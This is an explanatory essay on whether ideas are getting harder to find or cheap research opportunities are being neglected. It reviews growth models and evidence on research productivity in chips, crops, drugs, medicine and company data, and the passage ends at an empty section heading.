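# Are ideas getting harder to find, or are cheap opportunities being missed?

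## What do the two pictures of research claim?

Economists study research much as they study other kinds of production, by comparing inputs with outputs. The inputs are scientists, engineers and their equipment. The output is some measurable improvement, such as more transistors on a chip, higher maize yields or fewer deaths from heart disease. In the United States, the inputs have multiplied since the 1930s, while the pace of improvement in the whole economy has stayed steady or slowed.

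People tend to hold one of two pictures of research. On the depletion picture, earlier generations made most of the easy discoveries, so the remaining ones take more work. On the neglect picture, plenty of cheap and valuable findings are within reach today, but nobody pursues them because money, attention and time go to a few crowded areas. Both sides call the easy discoveries "low-hanging fruit".

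### Researchers multiplied and growth did not

Much of the argument depends on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Robert Solow worked out how to estimate it in the 1950s. He took the growth of American output per worker, subtracted the part that extra capital could account for, and treated the remainder as technical progress. Between 1909 and 1949 output per worker more than doubled while capital per worker rose only about 30%, and Solow attributed 87.5% of the gain to technical progress. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the Roots of Progress website, gives a clear account of this history. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes the effects of better organisation as well as inventions, but it is still the usual economy-wide measure of technical progress.

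Paul Romer tried to explain where technological progress came from, which Solow had not, in a 1990 paper that later won him a Nobel prize. He started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, and he needed a rule for how fast ideas accumulate. He assumed, partly for mathematical convenience, that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fixed number of them would deliver the same percentage growth for ever. Whether research opportunities were petering out, he wrote, "is an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve".

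In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (1995) found that growth had not risen in step with the number of researchers. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly 1 million by 1987, but growth in income per person rose nowhere near fivefold. The blogger Scott Alexander later calculated that if growth had kept pace with a 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930, an economy that grew 2% a year then would grow about 50% a year now. Jones proposed that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Other economists accepted his observation but resisted this explanation. Young, for example, argued in *Growth without Scale Effects* that a larger economy makes more products, so researchers spread out and the number working on each product need not rise.

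The same worry reached general readers through *The Great Stagnation* (2011), by the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen. He argued that America had lived off low-hanging fruit since colonial times. Reason's review, *Not So Stagnant*, lists three kinds: free land, technological breakthroughs, and "smart but uneducated kids". The book's description, which Econlib (2011) reproduced, includes the warning that "the trees are barer than we would like to think". Only the breakthroughs have much to do with research, so Cowen's thesis is wider than a claim about ideas, and the evidence for it is looser. A critical Cato Institute review objected that he gave no data on land prices, and that slow growth in median family income since 1973 coincided with fairly healthy growth in GDP per person. Cowen did not think the stagnation would be permanent, and he wrote in the subtitle that America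 "Will (Eventually) Feel Better".

Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, compares innovators to miners. Someone who publishes an idea makes it arrive sooner, but another person could have found a similar one. New ideas get harder to find as more are discovered, so the output of ideas falls unless the number of people looking for them grows fast enough to compensate. Karnofsky therefore expects stagnation unless population growth, wider access to research careers, or artificial intelligence prevents it. He considers reform of culture and institutions "smaller potatoes".

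Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts rough figures on the same worry. American income per person has grown by 2% a year since 1950. He attributes about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth, and most of the rest to longer schooling, a growing share of people in research and better use of talent. These other sources all have a ceiling, and he calculates that long-run growth will be 0.3% a year once they reach it.

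### The idea production function

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as progress divided by research effort. Progress usually means the yearly percentage growth of a measure such as chip density or TFP. They measure effort as the number of effective researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. A laboratory that spends $20 million a year when a skilled worker earns $100,000 has 200 effective researchers, even if it employs only 90 people and spends the rest on machines and materials. This measure also gives less weight to less able researchers, who earn less.

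When progress is measured in percentages, research productivity can fall even if researchers are no less effective. *Draft for comment* illustrates this with a sales team. A firm with five salespeople doubles its sales in a year. The next year it has ten, each selling as much as before, and it doubles its sales again. Growth divided by headcount has halved, though nobody has become worse at selling. Bloom and colleagues grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

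The idea production function ties these quantities together:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which might be transistors per chip or the TFP of a whole economy. S is research effort, measured in effective researchers. The constant α (alpha) is how much growth a unit of effort produces at a given level of technology. It includes anything that helps or hinders researchers and does not appear in S or A.

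The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much growth rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. At 0.75, which Bloom and colleagues try as a check on their results, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by only about 68%.

The exponent β (beta) matters most for depletion because it determines how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. At β = 0 productivity does not fall, and if λ is also 1 the formula is Romer's. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces less and less growth as A rises. Each doubling of A halves growth when β is 1 and cuts it to an eighth when β is 3. The sales team corresponds to β = 1, where each person keeps adding the same absolute amount. When β is above 1, that amount also shrinks. Jones's rough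 estimates of β are 3 for the American economy and 0.2 for chip density.

δ (delta), which is easily confused with β, is the yearly rate at which research productivity falls. Leaving duplication aside, δ equals β times the growth rate of technology. Chips have a very small β, but chip density grew by about 35% a year for decades, so δ is about 7% a year. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chip-makers advanced so quickly, even though each proportional step made the next only slightly harder.

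The formula also shows what steady growth requires. For A to grow at a constant percentage, the right-hand side must stay constant. As technology advances, A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The researchers' term, S^λ, has to grow just as fast to compensate, and it grows at λ times the growth rate of S. Setting the two rates equal gives:

steady growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

If λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort that rises by 4.5% a year sustains technical progress of 1.5% a year. If the number of researchers then stops rising, progress continues but slows. After about 22 years, the rate of progress has halved to 0.75% a year, and technology is about 26% more advanced than when the number of researchers stopped rising. The rate keeps falling after that.

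So a positive β is compatible with exponential growth as long as research effort also grows exponentially, which is roughly what Jones thinks happened in the twentieth century. *Draft for comment* argues that harder ideas alone don't explain stagnation, because if rising difficulty were the only force at work, progress should have been fastest in prehistory. People also get better at searching, by adding researchers and building better instruments, and the growth rate depends on the balance between the two.

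### What counts as neglect

The neglect picture has more scattered origins. One is the study of misallocation, the use of money, time or talent where it yields less than it would elsewhere. Jones credits Restuccia and Rogerson (2008) and Hsieh and Klenow (2009) with showing that misallocation among firms adds up to differences in TFP between countries. His example is Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades. He concludes that they must have used their resources worse, since they can hardly have lost ideas.

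The same reasoning applies to the people who do research. Jones estimates that only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work as researchers. He cites Brouillette's estimate that women were still less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and Bell and colleagues' finding that childhood exposure to inventive careers strongly influences who becomes an inventor.

Questions can be neglected as well as people. A reader who commented on *Draft for comment* objected to treating knowledge as one stock with one rate of return. The reader argued that each technology follows its own S-shaped curve, on which returns eventually taper off, and that funders who reward earlier positive results keep money in fields where returns are already tapering. In the strongest form of the neglect picture, this is the normal condition of science. On that view, researchers follow fashion and funding, nobody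 has the job of checking unglamorous questions, and a capable person with time to spare could find valuable results in almost any field with existing methods.

Here, a finding counts as neglected if known methods could deliver it for far less than it is worth and nobody is pursuing it. The test uses only what people knew beforehand. Suppose a trial of an old medicine for a new disease costs $2 million and has a one-in-twenty chance of revealing a benefit worth $500 million. The trial is worth $25 million on average, so it is neglected if nobody runs it, even if it would have failed.

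A chemist might find a useful compound with a single test that costs $100,000. If 10,000 compounds had looked equally promising beforehand, testing them all would have cost $1 billion, so the discovery looks cheap only because we now know which compound to pick. Anecdotes about "obvious" discoveries that took decades mix cases like this with cheap opportunities that really were missed, because they seldom mention the failed tests.

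### How both can be true

Depletion concerns how much effort progress takes on average over time, and neglect concerns how unevenly people spread their effort at one moment. Easy discoveries can therefore become scarcer every year while, at any given time, some fields still have plenty that no one has looked at.

In the formula, badly allocated research effort appears as a low α. If allocation was just as bad in 1950 as in 2000, α is the same in both years and cannot explain any fall in research productivity. If allocation got worse, α would fall, which in aggregate data would look very much like a positive β. Research productivity, like TFP, is a residual, so an obstacle anywhere between the laboratory and the market can lower it. Even a decline as large as the 18-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues report for chips is therefore weak evidence against neglect. Similarly, a striking case of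 neglect does little to rule out depletion.

The disagreement is about the size of the backlog of neglected opportunities. Jones observes that misallocation cannot fall below zero, so the gains from reducing it are limited. If he is right, ending neglect would raise the level of technology once without changing its long-run growth rate. Someone who believes in neglect can reply that new tools keep opening new questions, so the backlog refills. The reply has some force, but it requires the backlog to be large compared with what researchers find in an ordinary year, and the formula doesn't show whether it is.

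### If research labour became plentiful

If research labour permanently increased tenfold, then on the depletion picture, with λ = 1 and β = 3, growth would jump tenfold at first and fall back to its old rate as the extra researchers used up the easiest remaining discoveries. Technology would end up a little over twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been (ten to the power λ ÷ β). With heavy duplication, say λ = 0.5, the eventual gain would be under 50%.

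How long such a burst lasts depends heavily on β. In an example from Jones, an economy grows 4% a year when its long-run rate is 1%. Growth falls halfway back to the long-run rate in about 7 years if β is 3, and in 112 years if β is 0.2. On this picture, the largest and longest gains would come in fields like chips, where each step is only slightly harder than the last.

If the neglect picture is right, the first results would come quickly and cheaply, by known methods, and mostly in areas that had received little attention. The cost of a finding would stay low until these neglected opportunities ran out, then rise. Much would depend on where the new researchers worked, since ten times as many people studying the same fashionable questions would make no progress on the neglected ones.

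Both forecasts assume that a lack of labour is what limits research. In the abstract of their study of AI and growth, reprinted in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones warn that growth may be constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In research that could mean experiments, machines or patients. If extra labour cannot replace such an input, it is a bottleneck and would reduce the gains under either picture.

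Artificial intelligence makes the thought experiment a practical question. Many copies of a program that does part of a researcher's work can run at once, so research labour could grow far faster than the population. Jones gives this and the talent the world has so far missed as the two broad reasons why growth might not slow.

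## How much more research does progress now take in chips, crops and medicine?

In a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, Bloom and colleagues examined whether research productivity has fallen within individual industries as well as in the American economy as a whole. National totals could not answer this because, by Young's argument, research on each product could remain as productive as ever while the national figure fell. They therefore chose products with decades of data on both research and its results, then checked the pattern against company accounts.

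"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by a wage, because scientists' pay rises as a country gets richer and the same team costs more each decade. If the paper divided progress by dollars spent, research productivity would appear to fall even if a fixed number of scientists kept delivering the same growth. For the wage, it uses the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people go to college, though, the average graduate may become less able. This wage would then rise too slowly, making research effort look larger than it is. Repeating the calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage gave similar results.

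### The whole economy

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in the American economy as average TFP growth in each decade. To measure research effort, they started with investment in "intellectual property products", a national accounts category that is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years. Growth in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. The case for a decline therefore depends heavily on whether the extra spending was aimed at raising TFP, and some of it (on films, for instance) was not.

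Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased, and then began falling again.

Research productivity has also fallen in the national totals, which include the gains from new technologies. This counts against the objection that every technology runs into diminishing returns, but inventors keep research as a whole productive by opening new ones, as they did with steam, electricity and the semiconductor. Bloom and colleagues concede that the objection could still hold if all the additional researchers had gone into improving existing products while the number inventing new ones stayed the same. They think this unlikely, because no growth model they know of predicts it for an economy with a growing population.

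### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treated this as a constant growth rate of 35% a year, continuously compounded, from 1971 to 2014. If progress has slowed recently, research productivity has fallen more steeply than they estimated.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort in chips from the budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, which also do other research, it estimates how much of the budget to count from the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold after 1971 while transistor density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Had productivity stayed at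 its 1971 level, 18 times the effort would have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every six weeks.

How far research productivity fell depends on whose research is counted. It fell 8-fold if each firm's budget counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents. It fell 26-fold on a broader count that includes the whole budget of specialist chip firms but gives half weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips. The fall was 347-fold for Intel alone and 352-fold for Intel and its rival AMD together, but these two figures are poor guides to the industry. They mostly reflect Intel's growth from a start-up into a giant, as it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

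Allowing for duplicated research would make the fall in research productivity smaller but would not eliminate it. If λ is 0.75, an 18-fold increase in researchers amounts to about a 9-fold increase in useful effort, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 9 rather than 18. Undercounting early research is a bigger concern, because it would exaggerate the growth in effort. Bloom and colleagues tried to guard against this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Ideas borrowed from other fields, such as materials science, would raise measured productivity, so they could produce a false decline only if they had been more plentiful in the 1970s than later. Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence that they were.

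### Why chips combine a fast decline with a small β

β is δ divided by the growth rate of technology. For chips, it is 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2. For the whole economy, where TFP grew about 1.5% a year, it is 5 ÷ 1.5, or above 3.

With a β of 0.2, each doubling of chip density takes only 14 or 15% more research effort than the last. But chip-makers completed 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so the effort required rose about 18-fold. TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes about 46 years to double, and keeping growth at that rate after one doubling would take more than eight times as much research.

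Chip-makers kept hiring more researchers even as each one contributed a smaller percentage gain. So many other industries use chips that demand for better ones grew fast enough to justify the expense.

Any comparison of β between fields depends on the unit of progress. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the value of a computer to its owner. If the usefulness of chips had risen by only 7% a year over the same period, research productivity would still have fallen 7% a year, but β would be 1. Some of the gap between 0.2 and 3 may therefore come from measuring chips in transistors and the economy in TFP.

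### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

Crops suit this kind of study because the US Department of Agriculture has long recorded both yields and research spending. Bloom and colleagues measured progress as growth in the average harvest per planted acre, after smoothing out swings caused mostly by weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year.

They counted public and private American research in two ways. The narrow count covers only research on seeds through cross-breeding and genetic modification, including work on resistance to insects and tolerance of weedkillers. The broad count adds research on crop protection, such as weedkillers and pesticides. The changes below are for 1969 to 2009.

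| Crop | Effort, narrow | Productivity, narrow | Effort, broad | Productivity, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold |

Comparing the effort and productivity columns shows how yield growth changed for each crop. Corn yields were growing less than half as fast at the end of the period as at the start, and wheat yields about half as fast. Soybean yields were growing slightly faster. Cotton is the exception to the depletion picture. Its yield growth nearly tripled, which on the broad count outpaced the modest increase in research, so research productivity rose by 1.3% a year.

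The cotton result depends on which research is counted. On the narrow count of seed research, research productivity in cotton fell like the rest. That count may be the better measure if seeds drove most of the gain, but the broad count is better if pesticides did. Matt Clancy, who writes the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, also points out that research spending on cotton and wheat was roughly constant for long periods, while spending on corn and soybeans rose steeply on either count.

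On average across the four crops, research productivity fell about 6% a year on the narrow count and 4% on the broad one. Because yields rose slowly, these declines imply large values of β, between 3.7 and 7.2 for every crop except cotton. By this measure, further gains get harder much faster with each 1% rise in corn yields than with each 1% rise in the economy's TFP.

Other work on farming also suggests that progress is getting harder, but less dramatically. The economist Petra Moser cites an estimate by Andersen and colleagues that yields of major American crops grew 1.81% a year from 1936 to 1990 and 1.17% a year from 1990 to 2009. She also reports a calculation by Bloom's team that, across agriculture as a whole, effective research doubled between 1970 and 2007 while TFP growth declined slightly. That implies research productivity fell by somewhat more than half, far less than the 52-fold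 fall for corn seeds. Alston and Pardey, in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the Bloom team's method compares each year's research with the same year's growth, although research goes on raising farm output for years afterwards.

### New drugs and Eroom's law

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues first measured progress by the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year, rather than by percentage growth in the total number of drugs. This choice makes their thesis harder to support, because a steady number of approvals is a shrinking percentage of a growing list of existing drugs. They measured research effort using a yearly spending survey by PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies. The survey leaves out research that foreign companies do abroad.

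Research effort on new drugs rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity, measured by drug approvals relative to effort, fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, to about a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. Counting approvals treats every drug as equally important, although only two or three of those approved in a typical year become commercial successes.

Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, called the decline in drug research Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. They divided the number of new drugs that the FDA approved by the industry's research spending in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. Since 1950 this ratio had halved about every nine years, falling around 80-fold in total. The figures from Bloom's team for 1970 to 2007 imply a halving about every 11 years. Part of the difference arises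 because Bloom's team adjusted spending for skilled wages, which rose faster than prices.

The first of four main causes that Scannell and colleagues proposed for the decline in drug research productivity is the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug must improve on the best existing medicines, many of which are now cheap generics, much as a songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and their records were free. The second cause is a cautious regulator, which tightens its rules after each safety scandal and seldom relaxes them. The third is a tendency to throw money at the problem. Companies that had earned high returns hired more people and started more projects, often in a race to be first with a drug, and let costs rise.

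The fourth cause is the great faith companies put in molecular biology and in machines that test huge numbers of compounds against a single target in the body. These techniques made the early steps of research far cheaper, but drugs became no more likely to succeed in human trials. Scannell and colleagues suspected that the older practice of testing compounds in whole animals, and sometimes in patients, had been better at finding drugs that work.

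Only the Beatles problem has much in common with depletion, and even there, past successes reduce the value of new drugs without necessarily making them harder to discover. The other three causes concern rules, budgets and methods, which people could in principle change.

The decline that Scannell's team described stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that new drugs per dollar had risen since then. They attributed the rise mainly to better information, such as genetic evidence that a target plays a part in a disease, which helps companies choose which projects to pursue and which to drop early. The FDA's drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

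Spending has grown too. PhRMA's members spent about $50 billion on research in 2010 and about $100 billion in 2022. After inflation, the number of new drugs approved per dollar was perhaps a third to a half higher in the early 2020s than in 2010, which is a modest recovery compared with the earlier 80-fold fall. This comparison is rough because PhRMA's survey misses much of the spending by small companies outside it, which now develop many of the new drugs, and because about half of the drugs approved in 2023 and 2024 treat rare diseases, for which the FDA often accepts smaller trials.

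### Cancer and heart disease

Counting drugs doesn't measure how many people they help, so Bloom and colleagues also measured years of life saved. They used years rather than percentages because life expectancy has tended to rise by a constant amount, about 1.8 years per decade in the United States since 1950.

Their formula multiplies the share of deaths a disease causes by the average number of years a victim loses and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Suppose cancer causes a quarter of all deaths and each victim loses 20 years. A 1% fall in cancer mortality then saves 0.25 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.05 years per person, or 50 years per thousand people. For cancer, they calculated the death rate from survival in the five years after diagnosis. For heart disease, they used deaths per head among people aged 55 to 64, because much of the progress came from people never developing the disease.

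Figures for research spending by disease are hard to find, so the team measured research effort by counting the articles listed under each disease in PubMed, the main database of medical research. A second count included only articles on clinical trials. The cancer figures run from 1975 to 2006 and the heart disease figures from 1968 to 2011.

For all cancers together, the measured fall in research productivity depends heavily on whether research is counted by all articles or only by those on clinical trials. The number of articles rose 3.5-fold and productivity fell only 1.2-fold, or 0.6% a year, a pace at which it would take 116 years to halve. Articles on clinical trials rose 14-fold, and productivity by that count fell nearly 5-fold. Productivity fell more for breast cancer (8-fold by articles and 23-fold by trials) and heart disease (5-fold and 25-fold).

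The result for all cancers is nearly flat partly because of when the series begins. Years of life saved per thousand people climbed to more than 100 around 1990 and had dropped to about 60 by the 2000s, so productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. From 1985 to 2006, the gain from each published cancer trial shrank from more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people to just over 1. Bloom and colleagues take this rise and fall as a sign that in some areas ideas become easier to find before they become harder to find.

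Both the rise and the fall are open to doubt. Screening finds tumours earlier, so more patients survive five years from diagnosis even when treatment doesn't postpone death. The spread of screening could have inflated the gains around 1990 and made the later drop look worse than it was. The number of trial reports is also a rough measure of research effort, since a trial may enrol 50 patients or 50,000.

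### Company accounts

Chips, crops and medicine might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues turned to Compustat, a database of listed American companies' accounts. They began with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980. They used growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker, averaged over each decade, as signs of innovation. Earlier studies had found that a firm's market value jumps on news that it has won a patent, and that firms with more patents later grow faster.

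Research productivity fell on every measure. Measured by sales, it dropped 3.9-fold among 1,712 firms compared over two decades, 9-fold among 469 firms over three decades, and 40-fold among 149 firms over four. The average decline across all measures was about 9% a year, or roughly 15-fold over three decades. Firms varied widely, however. In the two-decade group, 22% became more productive at research, while only 3% stayed roughly constant.

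This is their least direct evidence. A firm's sales can rise because of a merger, a marketing campaign or a competitor's bankruptcy. Companies also tend to list their shares while they are young and growing fast, then grow more slowly as they mature, often while their research budgets keep rising. That life cycle alone would produce some decline in the ratio. The team had also excluded decades in which a firm shrank, reasoning that shrinking is not a result of innovation. When they kept those firms and set any growth below 1% to exactly 1%, the three-decade fall was 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold. When they also trimmed the fastest growers, it was 6-fold.

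### Germany and China

The United States has led the world in technology since the Second World War, and its growth after the war was unusually fast. A fall from that peak might reflect a return to normal more than a change in research. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) tested whether the pattern held elsewhere by applying the company method to Germany and China.

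Boeing and Hünermund's German data come from a yearly survey of innovation that ran from 1992 to 2017 and covered 64,902 firms, half of which had 31 employees or fewer. Participation is voluntary, and few firms answered for long enough to allow a comparison between decades, so the estimate based on sales uses 1,121 of them. Research productivity fell by 7.8% a year measured by sales, 7.0% by employment and 2.4% by sales per worker. The survey also recorded sales of new products, which the American accounts lack and which are closer to innovation than total sales are. Research productivity fell by 3.7% a year on that measure, though the estimate uses only 230 firms.

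The four average 5.2% a year, almost the same as the figure for the American economy. Larger firms with big research budgets account for most of it. Among typical German firms, research effort and research productivity both changed less than in the United States.

Research productivity has fallen much faster in China than in Germany. Boeing and Hünermund studied firms listed on the Chinese stock market between 2001 and 2019. The number of effective researchers grew by 21 to 24% a year, while research productivity fell by 15 to 29% a year, depending on the measure. In a later essay, *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), they calculated that at the average rate of decline, 23.8% a year, research productivity halves every 3 years in China, compared with every 13 years in Germany.

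Such a steep decline probably has little to do with ideas running out. The share of listed Chinese firms that did any research rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second, and many that already did research were expanding it from a small base, so growth could hardly have kept pace with the increase in research. Boeing and Hünermund warned against extrapolating from the decline. When they compared 2010–2014 with 2015–2019, it was 7.3% a year, much closer to the rates in Germany and the United States, and they read this as a sign that China was catching up with the technological frontier.

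## Does the measured decline show that ideas are harder to find?

The Chinese figures show that research productivity can fall steeply for reasons that have little to do with the supply of ideas, and several economists think the American figures have the same weakness. Some dispute how Bloom and colleagues measured progress, and others dispute how they measured effort. A third group blames the companies and markets that turn discoveries into growth.

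### Percentages and absolute gains

Some of the decline may, like the sales team's, appear only because progress is measured in percentages. Clancy gives the example of corn in a review of the evidence for the OECD. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. That yearly gain was 1.5% of yields at the start but only 1% at the end, so research productivity fell by a third when measured in percentages but did not fall when measured in bushels.

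A β of 1 means that a unit of research effort yields constant absolute gains. In chips, β is only 0.2, so the whole decline disappears when productivity is measured in absolute gains. Transistor density rose more than three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so a unit of effort added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors to a chip at the end as at the start.

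Constant absolute gains explain much less of the decline for the economy as a whole, where β is above 3. TFP that grows at 1.5% a year nearly triples in seventy years, so constant absolute gains would have produced a threefold fall in research productivity between the 1930s and the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues measured a 41-fold fall. Crop yields less than doubled between 1969 and 2009, so constant absolute gains would explain less than a twofold fall, but research productivity in corn seeds fell 52-fold. This explanation doesn't apply to drugs, because the drug series counts approvals rather than percentage growth.

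Economists use percentages because in their models steady percentage growth in income depends on steady percentage growth in technology. This is a demanding standard, and the blog Nintil quotes Scott Alexander's view that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs "ought to be our null hypothesis". On that view, research has always worked this way and nothing has gone wrong. That may be right, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because extra researchers still add less and less growth if each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last.

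### Counting patents instead of growth

TFP can slow for reasons unrelated to research. Clancy cites Vollrath, who attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving less between regions. One way to avoid this problem is to count what research produces before it reaches the economy.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked American patents from 1977 onwards to Census Bureau records of private employers, including the small and unlisted companies that earlier studies had missed. The omission had become more serious over time. Listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% at the start of the period to 55% at the end. Much earlier work had also concentrated on manufacturers, whose share of the most original patents fell from 73% to 12%.

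Research spending in these records nearly tripled after inflation, and patents per dollar rose by about half. Among listed companies alone, patents per dollar fell, as they had in the data that led economists in the 1990s to suspect that ideas were running out. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices. If they had divided by skilled wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues did, spending would have grown more slowly and patents per unit of research would have risen more.

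Another comparison follows each company over time. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% went on to get about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase was associated with nearly 5% more patents. These are correlations, and a company that has just had a good idea may both spend more and patent more. But for this to explain the rising trend, the effect of such good ideas would have to have grown over the decades, which would not suggest that ideas were getting harder to find.

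Fort and colleagues next checked whether the average company patented less over time, after adjusting for its research. They ran the test 18 ways, varying the kind of patent, the measure of research and the set of companies, and found a clear long-run decline in only two. One of those two is the most obvious version, which compares the number of patents with research spending. They concede that this result lends some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

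The last step, from patents to growth, became stronger. At the start of the period, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at companies whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But growth not explained by patents or by a company's size and age rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its 1977 level.

### More patents, but a smaller percentage

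Bloom and colleagues divide a growth rate by research effort, while Fort and colleagues divide the number of new patents by it. The two ratios can move in opposite directions. In Romer's model, researchers build on all existing ideas, so new ideas per researcher should rise in proportion to the stock of ideas. Patents per dollar rose by half. If the stock of ideas doubled over the same years, the percentage that a dollar of research added to it fell by a quarter. With any β between 0 and 1, each researcher produces more new ideas every year but adds a smaller percentage to the stock.

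In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott (2022) found that American companies produce more new knowledge when the existing stock is larger. This is evidence against a β above 1, at which each researcher produces fewer new ideas as knowledge accumulates, and so against Jones's estimate of 3 for the whole economy. But it is compatible with a β of one half.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the flow of patents and do not guarantee a rising growth rate, though they add that the total stock of patents did grow faster over the period, with large swings. But in their own breakdown of company growth, growth in patents predicted only 19 of the 70 percentage points by which patenting companies' sales grew between 1977 and 2017. In each five-year period it predicted between 1 and 4 points, with no upward trend, while research spending nearly tripled. Dividing that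 contribution by the spending suggests that research productivity fell to roughly a third of its earlier level. This calculation is rough because Fort and colleagues deliberately left out any sales that came from hiring more workers, and patents may have caused some of that hiring.

All of this assumes that counting patents is a fair way to count ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and many patents are worth nothing. The number granted also depends on the law, and American courts widened what companies could patent in the 1980s and 1990s, most notably in software. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with two measures of a patent's quality, one of which was how often other companies' patents cited it in its first five years.

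Fort and colleagues also used a method by Kelly and colleagues, which compares the texts of millions of patents to find those that resemble later patents but not earlier ones. They called the top 5% "breakthroughs". Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply with the personal computer and the internet, then fell sharply, but ended the period higher than they began.

The method identifies the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food as breakthroughs, but it measures only how much a patent influences the wording of later ones. An early patent in a fashionable field will score well if hundreds of similar patents follow, even if the field produces little of use. A drug that cures a rare disease will score badly if it inspires no imitators. Counting breakthroughs is a better way to measure ideas than counting all patents, but a boom in one kind of technology can dominate the count.

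Counts of ideas in science don't settle the question either. Clancy reports that the number of papers per author held steady through the twentieth century and has since risen slightly. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in fixed-size samples of paper titles and found that the number grew for most of the period after 1900 but has fallen since about 2005. Collison and Nielsen asked scientists to choose the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries. Their answers gave no clear sign that discoveries had become more important since the 1940s, though far more people were doing research. Clancy concludes that nobody has measured ideas directly and that it isn't clear how anyone would.

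### Good ideas that fail in the market

If companies still produce good ideas, something else must explain slow growth. Karthik Tadepalli, in a 2025 essay for the magazine Asterisk, argues that markets are at fault. He imagines better and better seeds that farmers don't buy, because they haven't heard of them or don't want to risk a harvest. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

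He cites studies of how well the American economy rewards its better companies. Decker and colleagues found that the average company's productivity kept growing as before, but that less productive companies gained market share from more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates attributed nearly all of the fall in business dynamism to lagging companies no longer catching up with the leaders. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, also lists slower labour force growth and lobbying by large incumbents as possible causes.

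Tadepalli took his threefold rise in breakthroughs per research dollar from the first version of the patent study, from April 2025. The 2026 revision is less favorable, showing a rise followed by a collapse. He also cites the first version's finding that the stock market put a lower value on the average new patent than it used to. He reads this as a sign that companies were making better technology for smaller rewards, but it could equally mean that the patents were worth less.

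Worsening markets may well explain much of the recent slowdown in growth, but they are a poor explanation for the fall in research productivity since the 1930s, most of which comes from the 23-fold increase in research effort. To cancel the effect of the extra research, markets would have had to get worse at turning ideas into growth by about 4% a year for seventy years. Tadepalli's evidence mostly concerns the decades since about 1980, and none of it suggests a decline that large. Poor markets also can't easily explain the drug figures, because the FDA approves a drug before anyone sells it.

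### Higher returns that do not last

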